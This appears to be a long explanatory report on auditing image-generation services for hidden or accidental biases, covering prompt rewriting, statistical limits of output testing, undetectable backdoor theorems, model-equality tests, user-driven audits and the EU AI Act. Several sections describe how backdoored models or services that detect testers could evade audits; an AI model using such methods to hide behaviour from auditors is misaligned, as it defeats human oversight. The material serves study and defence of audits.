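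OpenAI's Responses API returns the rewritten prompt in the `revised_prompt` field, but OpenAI says that GPT image models don't return that field through the simpler Images API. Its description of the field doesn't make clear whether those models skip rewriting there or only leave the rewritten prompt out of the reply. If they skip it, a customer could get a rewritten prompt from the Responses API, then send both the original and the rewrite to the same image model through the Images API. That would be a better test than using Flux.

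Newer models also make decisions after the rewrite. GPT-Image-2.6, released on November 4, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, has a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before drawing. The setting is high by default, and OpenAI warns that higher complexity can introduce unwanted changes. A planned detail could therefore appear in a picture without appearing in the revised prompt. A customer can run the same prompt at low and high complexity and compare the bias rates, although the low setting may still involve some planning.

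Google's replacements for Imagen have a similar setting, the thinking level. In the Chinese version of its migration guide, *從 Imagen 遷移至 Gemini Nano Banana 模型*, Google recommends a minimal level for customers of the fast Imagen 4 model and a high level for customers of the standard one. Developers can read the model's "thoughts", but these are harder to use in a WORLDVIEW-style comparison than a single rewritten prompt they could paste into another model.

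xAI's generator dropped out of the audit when its API stopped returning rewritten prompts, but the field for them remains in some software. The example response in fal's *Grok Imagine Image*, a reseller's page for the model, describes `revised_prompt` as the enhanced prompt behind the image and shows it empty. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated on November 17, covers the current model's price and resolution without mentioning rewritten prompts. An empty field could mean that xAI stopped rewriting or that it stopped showing the rewrites. Urman and colleagues say it's the second.

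Disclosing a rewrite isn't technically difficult. Venice, a smaller service, returns the rewritten prompt with the image if it used one, and omits it if it used the original. Customers can therefore tell whether their prompt was rewritten, which they can't do from the empty string xAI returns.

The easiest precaution for a platform operator is to use an access route that returns the rewritten prompt and store that prompt with each picture. The text takes up little space, and once the provider retires the model, the operator may have no other way to find out whether a skew came from the rewritten prompts.

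## What output checks cannot rule out

An operator can store every revised prompt, count every picture and still find nothing wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on which prompts the operator tested, what kind of manipulation it is worried about and whether its customers get the same service it tested.

### What zero findings show

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a service's log, makes one picture from each and looks for a certain company's logo. None of the pictures has it. If the logo's true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

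$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor checks 3,000 random pictures and finds no instance of a particular logo, the auditor can be 95% confident that the logo appears in fewer than 0.1% of the tool's pictures. On a service that makes 10 million pictures a day, the logo could still appear in almost 10,000 of them.

The bound also holds only for that mix of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for a backpack, the auditor has seen about three backpacks and can conclude from the exact formula only that the logo's rate on backpacks is below 63%. Jang and colleagues got their logo onto 48.5% of backpacks. A manipulation like theirs would leave all three backpacks clean about 14% of the time, and its overall rate of about 0.05% would be within the auditor's bound. An auditor who generated 3,000 images of backpacks instead could put the 0.1%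 limit on backpacks, but would learn nothing about the logo's rate on mugs.

Two common shortcuts make the bound weaker than it looks. If the software that checks for logos finds only 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Reusing prompts weakens it more. If the 3,000 pictures come from 100 prompts and the manipulation affects either all or none of a prompt's pictures, the auditor has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3%.

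When an attribute also appears in clean pictures, a clean result is a rate close to the baseline, not zero. With 1,000 independent pictures and a baseline of 18.2%, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a planted rise of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines the gap between test prompts and real ones. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. If a trigger has probability $\varepsilon$ of appearing in each test, a tester needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ tests to keep the chance of missing it below $\eta$. For a 5% chance of a miss, this is about $3/\varepsilon$ tests.

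Srivastava also proves that better analysis can't make up for the missing prompts. Suppose a trigger appears in one test prompt in 60,000 and the auditor samples 10,000. In one community, a tenth of all prompts contain the trigger, so the community's rate of harmful pictures is 10% if the model is backdoored and 0% if it is clean. If both are equally likely, every method of estimating that rate from the test results will be wrong by at least 2 percentage points on average. The auditor can fix this by testing that community's prompts.

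A long run of failed attempts to find a trigger isn't a good measure of progress. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies how many queries a tester needs to find any working trigger in an image classifier. Hwang and Seok construct two families of backdoored classifiers that look equally hard to search. Each model in one family has a counterpart in the other with the same working triggers, and every query returns each label equally often across the models in each family.

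In one family, the harmless answers can halve the number of remaining suspect models each time, while in the other they may eliminate only one at a time. With 48 possible models, the best strategy needs 5 queries in the worst case for the first family and 15 for the second. If the tester records only whether the trigger worked, both families need 47 queries.

Hwang and Seok's work suggests that auditors should keep the whole image from a failed test, because details other than the suspected attribute could narrow the search. But their tester, unlike an auditor of a public image service, has a complete list of the possible backdoored models and knows which label the attacker wants.

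### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

More queries would eventually expose all the manipulations above. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a theorem about backdoors that more queries don't help detect. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

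According to the theorem, a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure, and no efficient tester who can only query the model can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Without the key, the tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Seeing some of the firm's altered applications doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

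The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An "efficient" tester is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited time could try every input, but this would take too long for problems of realistic size.

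For two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that, under further cryptographic assumptions, remain undetectable even to a tester with all the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than undetectability from queries alone, because a tester with the weights can also run every test that needs only queries.

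Later work has extended these stronger results in several directions:

| Work | What it adds | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Deep networks with visible weights, and language models | The developer must first scramble the network with a technique that is still impractical |
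| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) | Image classifiers that someone has already trained | Protects only against testers with limited computing power |
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Deep networks, with protection even against unlimited computing power | The first layer must be a fixed random one, with limits on the others |

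The backdoors in the last row let their owner find, for any input, a very different input that gets almost the same output. This is less useful to an attacker than choosing the output freely.

Bogdanov and colleagues note that, in one of the 2022 constructions for simple networks, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as the ones the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage. This criticism doesn't affect the general theorem about testers who can only send queries.

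These proofs cover classifiers and language models, not text-to-image generators. Image generators are unlikely to be immune, since a long prompt has room for a secret code. Prompt revision, in which a language model paraphrases the prompt, might provide some accidental protection because it would probably destroy a code hidden in the wording. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input and averages the results. They warn that it fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and uses larger changes to trigger the backdoor. Prompt revision would also fail if the attacker controlled the model that paraphrases the prompt.

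Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reply to the 2022 theorem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They show that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor using only queries, without detecting it. Their method relies on properties of the correct answers, which makes sense for a classifier. But a picture of a doctor has no single correct skin colour or background, so it is unclear what the method could rely on instead.

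### Why ordinary users are harder to manipulate secretly

The theorem is much less worrying if the main fear is mass manipulation. None of these papers makes the following argument about image services, so it is an inference from their definitions and not a proved result.

An undetectable backdoor has to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on almost all ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoored inputs "must have vanishing density" in the ordinary data, since the model would otherwise become measurably less accurate. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the changes in behaviour as "essentially measure zero" across the population. In practice, only someone with the key can trigger the backdoor.

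An attacker who wants to influence ordinary users needs a manipulation that works on prompts people type without a secret key and that changes enough pictures to matter. Anyone can type the same prompts. If the manipulation affects 1% of them, 300 randomly chosen prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. With enough pictures from those prompts, the difference from a clean model's pictures will be measurable.

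It seems unlikely that an attacker could change the pictures in a way that influences people but that no test can measure, because the auditor can test people too. If a slightly gloomier picture changes how viewers feel about its subject, an experiment that shows viewers both versions can measure the effect, even if nobody can point to the difference.

Srivastava's findings on testers who choose each prompt based on earlier results support the same conclusion. If triggers are scattered at random among all possible prompts, even these testers have only a small chance of hitting one with each prompt, but users also hit them just as rarely on average. To keep a trigger rare for every such tester but common in real use, the deployed system needs information that the tester doesn't have.

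This argument shows only that mass manipulation leaves statistical traces. Those traces can take a long search to find if the trigger is a pair of words, and they may look like ordinary bias if there is no clean baseline for comparison.

The more serious exception is an attacker who adds the key to users' prompts for them. A photo app, for example, could send its customers' prompts to someone else's image model and secretly add a key to each one. The customers would type ordinary prompts and get manipulated pictures, while an auditor who queried the model directly would find nothing, however long the test. Srivastava proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, a deployed system with secret information can misbehave on every request while an efficient tester without the secret can't distinguish the model from a safe one. An auditor could get around this by testing the app, which would add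 the key to the auditor's prompts too.

### Is everyone getting the same service?

Even if an auditor tests the right product, the results may not apply to everyone who uses it. The provider may replace the model the day after the audit. In a chat product, a user's earlier messages can change the request that reaches the image model, and a company could use different rules or filters in different countries. An auditor with one new account in one country has tested only one version. A service could also treat suspected testers differently from other users, so customers may get worse results than the auditor did.

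An auditor can at least check for differences between two versions statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for language models. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and some cut costs by running them with less precise numbers, which can change the answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the original model and to the company's API, then measures the distance between the two sets of answers:

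$$\text{distance} = \overline{k(A,A')} + \overline{k(B,B')} - 2\,\overline{k(A,B)}$$

Here $k$ is a measure of similarity, and the bars are averages over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The first two terms compare answers within each set, and the last compares answers across the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

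For $k$, Gao and colleagues counted the positions where two answers had the same token. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, this method detected models with reduced precision or an added watermark a median of 77.4% of the time across their tests. It almost always detected a completely different model, but distinguished closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

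Researchers tested 31 API versions of four Llama models, sold by nine companies in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave significantly different answers from the models Meta had published, and some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

An operator could use the same test to check whether a service has changed, by running a fixed set of prompts every week and comparing the new outputs with the old ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, the operator should expect two or three false alarms a year, so may prefer a stricter threshold. Even a real change in the outputs could come from a routine update.

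Gao and colleagues left image models to future work, but the method adapts easily if $k$ measures the similarity of two pictures. The choice of $k$ determines what the test can find. A $k$ based on CLIP would probably detect a new drawing style but could miss a change in doctors' skin colour. If $k$ is instead 1 when two pictures have the same label for an attribute and 0 otherwise, the distance is $2(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two bias rates. The test then only compares bias rates, and can't find a change in any attribute that nobody labelled.

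Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, may be easier to notice. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could often detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages, even after only 42 training steps. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning might therefore cause small changes across many unrelated prompts. But a careful attacker would try to hide these changes, which nobody did in this experiment.

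A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of language models. It warns that a pass doesn't prove a reseller is serving the real model, because the test compares answers only on the sampled prompts.

### Checking which image model is behind an API

Researchers have built narrower tests for image services that check whether a reseller claiming to offer an expensive model is secretly using a cheap one. The researchers look for a strange prompt that only the real model gets wrong, rather than comparing ordinary pictures.

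*VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and searches for five extra characters that make the real model draw something else. In one case, the real model drew an excavator while the other models still drew cats. The search took an average of 122 to 283 queries, depending on the model. The tester then sends the same prompt to the reseller and uses CLIP scores to check whether its pictures differ from the original request about as much as the real model's do.

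In the main test, the method was right 90% to 98% of the time on four models, including DALL-E 3. The exact figures are uncertain, since accuracy for the Hunyuan DiT model was 98% in this test but 88% to 89% in two others in the same paper. The researchers also checked one real reseller of DALL-E 3 and two models hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. All three appeared to match their descriptions.

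Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, look for prompts that the real model can't make up its mind about. One made a model called Openjourney switch at random between blueberries and unrelated portraits, while other models consistently drew blueberries. The tester makes 10 pictures and calculates

$$C = |2r - 1|$$

where $r$ is the share that depart from the original request. $C$ is 0 for an even split and 1 if all 10 pictures agree. If the reseller's pictures are at least as inconsistent as the real model's, the test accepts its claim.

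The test averaged 96% accuracy across five open-weight models. Accuracy was 100% for four of them and 80% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where half of the accepted claims were false. A single wrong match in five comparisons would produce the Stable Diffusion 2.1 figures, so the test needs a larger trial. It also depends on the model's owner, who must use the weights to create the prompt and then give it to customers.

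These tests can't show that a model is clean, because a genuine model with a backdoor from its own developer would pass. They would help an operator that buys images through a reseller, since they might catch a copy that the reseller had tampered with. Guo and colleagues could tell a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the original 73% of the time after 3,000 steps of further training and 93% after 10,000. They used ordinary training data, though, and an attacker who changed only a few weights might leave the model's response to the test prompt unchanged.

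None of this work compares the pictures that different customers of one service receive. To check for personal or regional differences, an auditor would have to send the same prompts from several accounts and countries and compare the results in the same way.

### Intent and the case for more access

Even a perfect measurement of what every customer receives wouldn't reveal why the pictures are skewed. Some skews are more suspicious than others, such as one that begins in the week a company signs an advertising deal. But accidental skews are so common that even a suspicious one may be an accident. If accidental skews of a certain kind are 1,000 times as common as deliberate ones, and an auditor finds a pattern that deliberate skews are 50 times as likely to produce, the odds are still 20 to 1 that the skew is accidental.

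Even an invented logo, which is strong evidence of planting, doesn't show who planted it or whether the provider knew.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues cite problems like these in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They point out that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors guess which ones matter and often miss backdoors. They also argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 3/n bound, for example, assumes that the auditor's prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter.

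Casper and colleagues also object that output-only access prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately, which makes it hard to tell whether a skew comes from a prompt rewriter or the image model. Output-only tests can also mislead, because a developer that knows the standard tests can fix its answers to those and leave the underlying flaw in place. For example, an image service could balance its pictures for "a photo of a doctor" and no other prompt. Casper and colleagues say that training data and internal documents can help trace a problem to a deliberate choice, and can show how the developer responded when its own tests found it.

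The best defence of output tests is that they examine the product people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to outputs should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. Auditors can easily repeat the tests and use them on any kind of model without knowing how it works. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since the next customer may not get the same service.

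Even so, outputs can reveal things that weights don't. In the experiment by Urman and colleagues, rewritten prompts made Flux draw many more Union Jacks. An auditor with complete access to Flux's weights, but not to the prompt rewriter, could not have predicted this. Output tests are also cheap to run and usually don't need the provider's permission or help, which matters when the provider is under suspicion.

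Google took the argument further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as output tests. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and Google was arguing for less scrutiny of its own products. The claim is fairly plausible for measuring how often a service draws women as doctors, because source code won't contain that number, but much less plausible for finding out whether an employee planted a backdoor.

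Even with access to a model's internals, an auditor may miss a backdoor, because simple networks can contain undetectable ones. But many complaints don't depend on intent. If a newspaper finds a company's logo on a tenth of the backpacks in a service's images, it can publish the result, and customers can demand a fix whatever the cause. To accuse the provider of selling the logo placement, the newspaper would need evidence such as a contract, an internal email or a witness.

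## Pooled user reports and access beyond outputs

A newspaper investigating a service can use pictures its readers already have, as well as making its own. Suppose a balanced service would show men in half of its pictures of doctors, but this one shows them in 60%. A thousand users each type "a photo of a doctor" and get four pictures.

The strongest evidence one user can get is a set of four men. About 6% of users would get one from the balanced service and 13% from the skewed one, so even this result only doubles the odds that the service is skewed. The users together have 4,000 pictures, of which about 2,400 show men, compared with the 2,000 expected from a balanced service. The standard deviation of that total is about 32 pictures, so chance can't plausibly explain an excess of 400. Forty users, with 160 pictures between them, would usually be enough, since the standard formula gives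 a required sample of only about 150.

A large pool also allows comparisons that an auditor with one account can't make. If 500 of the users live in one country and 500 in another, the gap between the two groups' rates has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a 10-point skew that affected just one country would be obvious.

Pooling helps less with rare triggers. The median user in the DiffusionDB log wrote 62 prompts, so a thousand such users would have written 62,000. A trigger found in one prompt in 10,000 would appear about six times, probably for six different users.

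### Why complaints are not a sample

The example assumes that every user shares every picture. In practice, the pictures are in private accounts, only the operator can see all of them, and users choose which ones to post.

That choice can skew the reports even when the service isn't skewed. Suppose the service is perfectly balanced, but users report every set with three or four men and only half of the other sets. About 656 of the thousand users would report, and men would make up 57% of their 2,625 pictures. By a standard test, a share that far above 50% would be practically impossible by chance. More reports would make the false result look more certain.

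Pooled pictures of "people" also mean little without the exact prompts, because the share of men can depend heavily on the wording, as Balestrio's test showed. Some reports may be fake. A watermark can confirm that a picture came from the service, but not that the user typed "doctor" rather than "male doctor".

Software that records everything would avoid most of these problems. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes MapMyFeed, a browser extension that tracks what volunteers do as they audit a recommendation feed and displays the results on a live dashboard. A similar extension for image services could save every prompt with all its pictures. The volunteers might still be unusual, but they would have joined before seeing the pictures, so they couldn't pick out the striking ones.

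The extension should also save refusals, since a blocked request produces no image for users to post. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults in image generators, recommends reporting the refusal rate next to the bias score when a generator declines 20% or more of the prompts about race or religion. It also recommends using at least three seeds and two automatic judges from different model families, and the two judges it used agreed on only 77% of images.

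The figures for seeds show how quickly repetition helps. Bias scores from two single seeds had a correlation of $r = 0.62$. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ such scores gives

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{3 \times 0.62}{1 + 2 \times 0.62} = 0.83$$

for three seeds, which matches the benchmark's published figure. Ten seeds would raise it to 0.94.

Even a complete record needs a baseline that everyone accepts. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* is a public tool that generates 15,000 images with a model and compares them with US demographic data. Anyone can look up the models it has already audited or pay to audit another. It covers only models on the hosting site Replicate, and US demographics are a poor baseline for judging a complaint from Brazil.

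### What users find when they audit together

Users have organised audits on their own. Twitter users, for example, complained that the site's automatic cropping favoured light-skinned people over dark-skinned ones. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) then formally tested the cropping across race and gender. It also argued that not every complaint could be settled by measurement, because a crop centred on a woman's body can be demeaning even if the software doesn't systematically do this to women.

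In 2021, researchers introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for this activity. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that in the cases those researchers reviewed, users came together on their own to form and test theories about bias. Follow-up work in 2022, based on interviews, diary studies and workshops, found that people's own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked, and that discussing what they found helped them understand it much better. But *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that the many users involved may not share a consistent goal or have an explicit one.

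*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) argues for involving users because an expert audit can test only what the experts think of. Some of the best evidence comes from people with specialised knowledge. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 25 people with disabilities reviewed generated images and identified stereotypes that existing lists of harms had missed, such as showing disabled people as sad, lonely and mostly in wheelchairs.

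Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, found something similar with 17 teenagers, who tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. Two of them noticed errors that a professional auditor would probably have missed. One girl who knew a lot about sharks noticed that a picture showed the wrong species, and another, who crocheted, saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches.

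The teenagers marked 32 attempts as successful, and the researchers agreed with all of them. Agreement was easy to reach because "breaking" a system meant getting anything that the teenagers considered wrong, disagreed with or thought could be harmful. One participant typed "future president" shortly before the US election and got a particular candidate, which the researchers describe as a strong bias. Any picture of a future president has to show somebody, so only the rate across many pictures could establish a strong bias.

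Comparing models seems to help users notice bias more than looking harder at one model's pictures. Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Twice*, showed 15 people eight pictures from one model, then added eight from each of three others. For the prompt "an intern working in the city of Pittsburgh", one participant first noticed only that everyone was outdoors. After seeing the other models' pictures, she noticed that the darker-skinned interns wore construction clothes and the lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. People who used Portuguese or Chinese also found that English prompts produced more accurate pictures, which an English-only audit would have missed.

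According to the abstract, most participants switched from studying single pictures to looking for overall patterns, but the findings include only four who reported doing so. Everyone also saw the single model first, so the improvement could have come from having 32 pictures instead of eight, or from a second look, rather than from comparing different models. The researchers call this a pilot and propose a larger controlled experiment.

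*WeAudit* (2025) is a larger attempt to organise the whole process, with an interface called TAIGA for auditing image generators and discussing the results. In its study, 45 students audited Stable Diffusion over three weeks and filed 164 reports. The researchers also recruited 84 people to verify reports and consulted 10 AI practitioners. The students noticed some of the harms only when they compared sets of pictures.

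However, dozens of the reports were too unclear to be very useful, and the students' tags clustered around race and gender. Requiring a majority of checkers to confirm each report also lost some reports from minorities. If only one checker in ten would recognise a particular stereotype, a majority of five random checkers would confirm it less than 1% of the time. It would be better to ask checkers whether the reported feature is in the pictures, which most people can judge, and let those who know the stereotype explain the harm.

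Race and gender are reasonable places to start looking, but a planted skew could involve an object such as a wall or a hat. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* reports that participants in user studies have recognised biases related to gender, race, age, disability, occupation, facial expression, class and culture. All of these have an obvious social meaning. Training can narrow people's attention further. After Solyst and colleagues gave the teenagers a 15-minute lesson on bias, the share of their prompts that concerned identity rose from 11% to 48%, while the share that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%.

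Huang, Eslami and colleagues tried to widen the search with software. They first interviewed five people with auditing experience, who most commonly looked at about 10 pictures at a time and relied heavily on intuition. An early version of their tool used a vision-language model to list the objects and attributes in 30 pictures and displayed them in a diagram, with larger circles for more common features. A yellow wall that appeared in half the pictures could show up as a large circle, even if nobody had thought to check the walls. The interviewees said the diagram helped them see things they had missed, but three found it too dense to read.

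The finished tool, which also uses a language model to suggest prompts and criteria, led 24 participants to explore more prompts, pictures and criteria than they did without guidance. The study measured how widely people searched, but not how often they were right. The Maldaner, Solyst and *WeAudit* teams also had people audit ordinary systems with no planted biases, so their results give no recall or false positive rate for user audits. An experiment with a known backdoor would provide both. Until someone runs one, user reports are best treated as suggestions for an auditor to test on new pictures.

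### What each further kind of access adds

Even a well-run pool still consists of outputs. The next table compares what an investigator could learn from other kinds of access.

| Access | Blind spot it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs, grouped by prompt word | Words that no tester would think to try | Whether an association is planted or ordinary |
| Revised prompts | Whether the rewriter asked for the attribute | Why it did, and what the image model adds |
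| Fixed seeds | Random variation between two versions of a picture | What caused a difference |
| Reference model | What the clean rate should be | Any fault the reference model shares |
| File checksums | Whether someone altered a file after release | Whether the released file was clean |
| Weights | How the model responds inside to each word | Well-hidden backdoors, and the rest of the service |
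| Training data and company records | Where the skew came from and who knew | Anything nobody kept or wrote down |

Some kinds of access are much more useful together, such as a reference model and control over seeds. Suppose a manipulation changes 10 of every 100 doctors from light-skinned to dark-skinned and leaves the others alone. A tester who makes 100 pictures with each model, using different seeds, might count 18 dark-skinned doctors from the reference model and 28 from the suspect one. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. If both models use the same seeds and the manipulation leaves each scene otherwise unchanged, the tester sees 10 doctors change in one direction and none in the other. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur only 0.2% of the time.

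Comparing pictures made from matching seeds could help even before the tester finds the trigger. Further training changes a model's weights, so many ordinary pictures would probably differ slightly from the reference model's. The tester would need the same software and settings for both models, and a harmless update would also cause differences. The comparison could miss a backdoor in the program code if that code did nothing until the trigger appeared.

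A checksum is a quick check, but it shows only whether a file has been changed. It is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and with a secure method any change to the file gives a different code. An operator that downloads an open-weight model from a sharing site can compare the file's checksum with the one the original developer published. This would expose a backdoored copy like those Naseh and colleagues made, provided the operator gets the correct checksum from the developer and not from whoever uploaded the copy. It wouldn't expose a logo that the original model had learned from doctored training pictures without the developer's knowledge. Customers of a remote service can't use this check because they never receive the file.

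Casper and colleagues explain that access to weights lets auditors mount stronger attacks on a model, study how it works and train it further. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that this level of access usually excludes the training data, even when it includes the training procedure and source code. An auditor could therefore find that a model associates backpacks with a logo but be unable to find the training images that caused this. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since a clean result means much less if the auditor saw only outputs.

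Providers are likely to resist deeper access most. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the more an auditor receives, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. For most disputes about a skew, it makes sense to ask first for revised prompts, fixed seeds and a stable older version of the model. These would settle many questions about where the skew arose without revealing the weights.

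### Who can demand it

A platform operator can ask for such access when it negotiates a contract, but an ordinary customer has little bargaining power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

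Many image generators probably count as general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. A model that only sharpens images or fills in damaged parts is too narrow to count, however much computation it took, but an unusually versatile model can count even if it falls below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

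Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and give separate documentation to companies that build products on the models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for companies covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. These details could help an operator trace a skew to a particular dataset. Free, open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but their providers must still publish a summary of the training content.

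These rules don't fit planted manipulations well. Someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Planting a backdoor like the ones Naseh and colleagues made would use far less, and the original provider's documentation would not mention the change.

Skewed outputs also do not in themselves breach the Act. The basic duties cover documentation, copyright and the training summary, and none requires, for example, balanced images of doctors. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, but the Act presumes such risk only above $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred times the ordinary threshold. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

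Prompt rewriting raises another difficulty because it happens in the service, not in the image model. The AI Office can monitor the whole system when one company provides both the system and the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's image tool. That power would not cover a separate photo app that secretly rewrote its customers' prompts before sending them to OpenAI.

Article 89 of the Act gives companies that build on a model the right to file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. A platform operator with this right can be important to users because it can combine their reports with its own logs. However, the complainant may never see all of an investigation's findings, because the European Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

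Article 5 of the Act deals with manipulation more directly. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A hidden module that made every picture of a political group slightly gloomier might qualify. But the ban also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Counting gloomy pictures can't establish that, so a complainant would need evidence of how the pictures affected viewers, such as an experiment comparing the choices of people shown the altered and unaltered versions.
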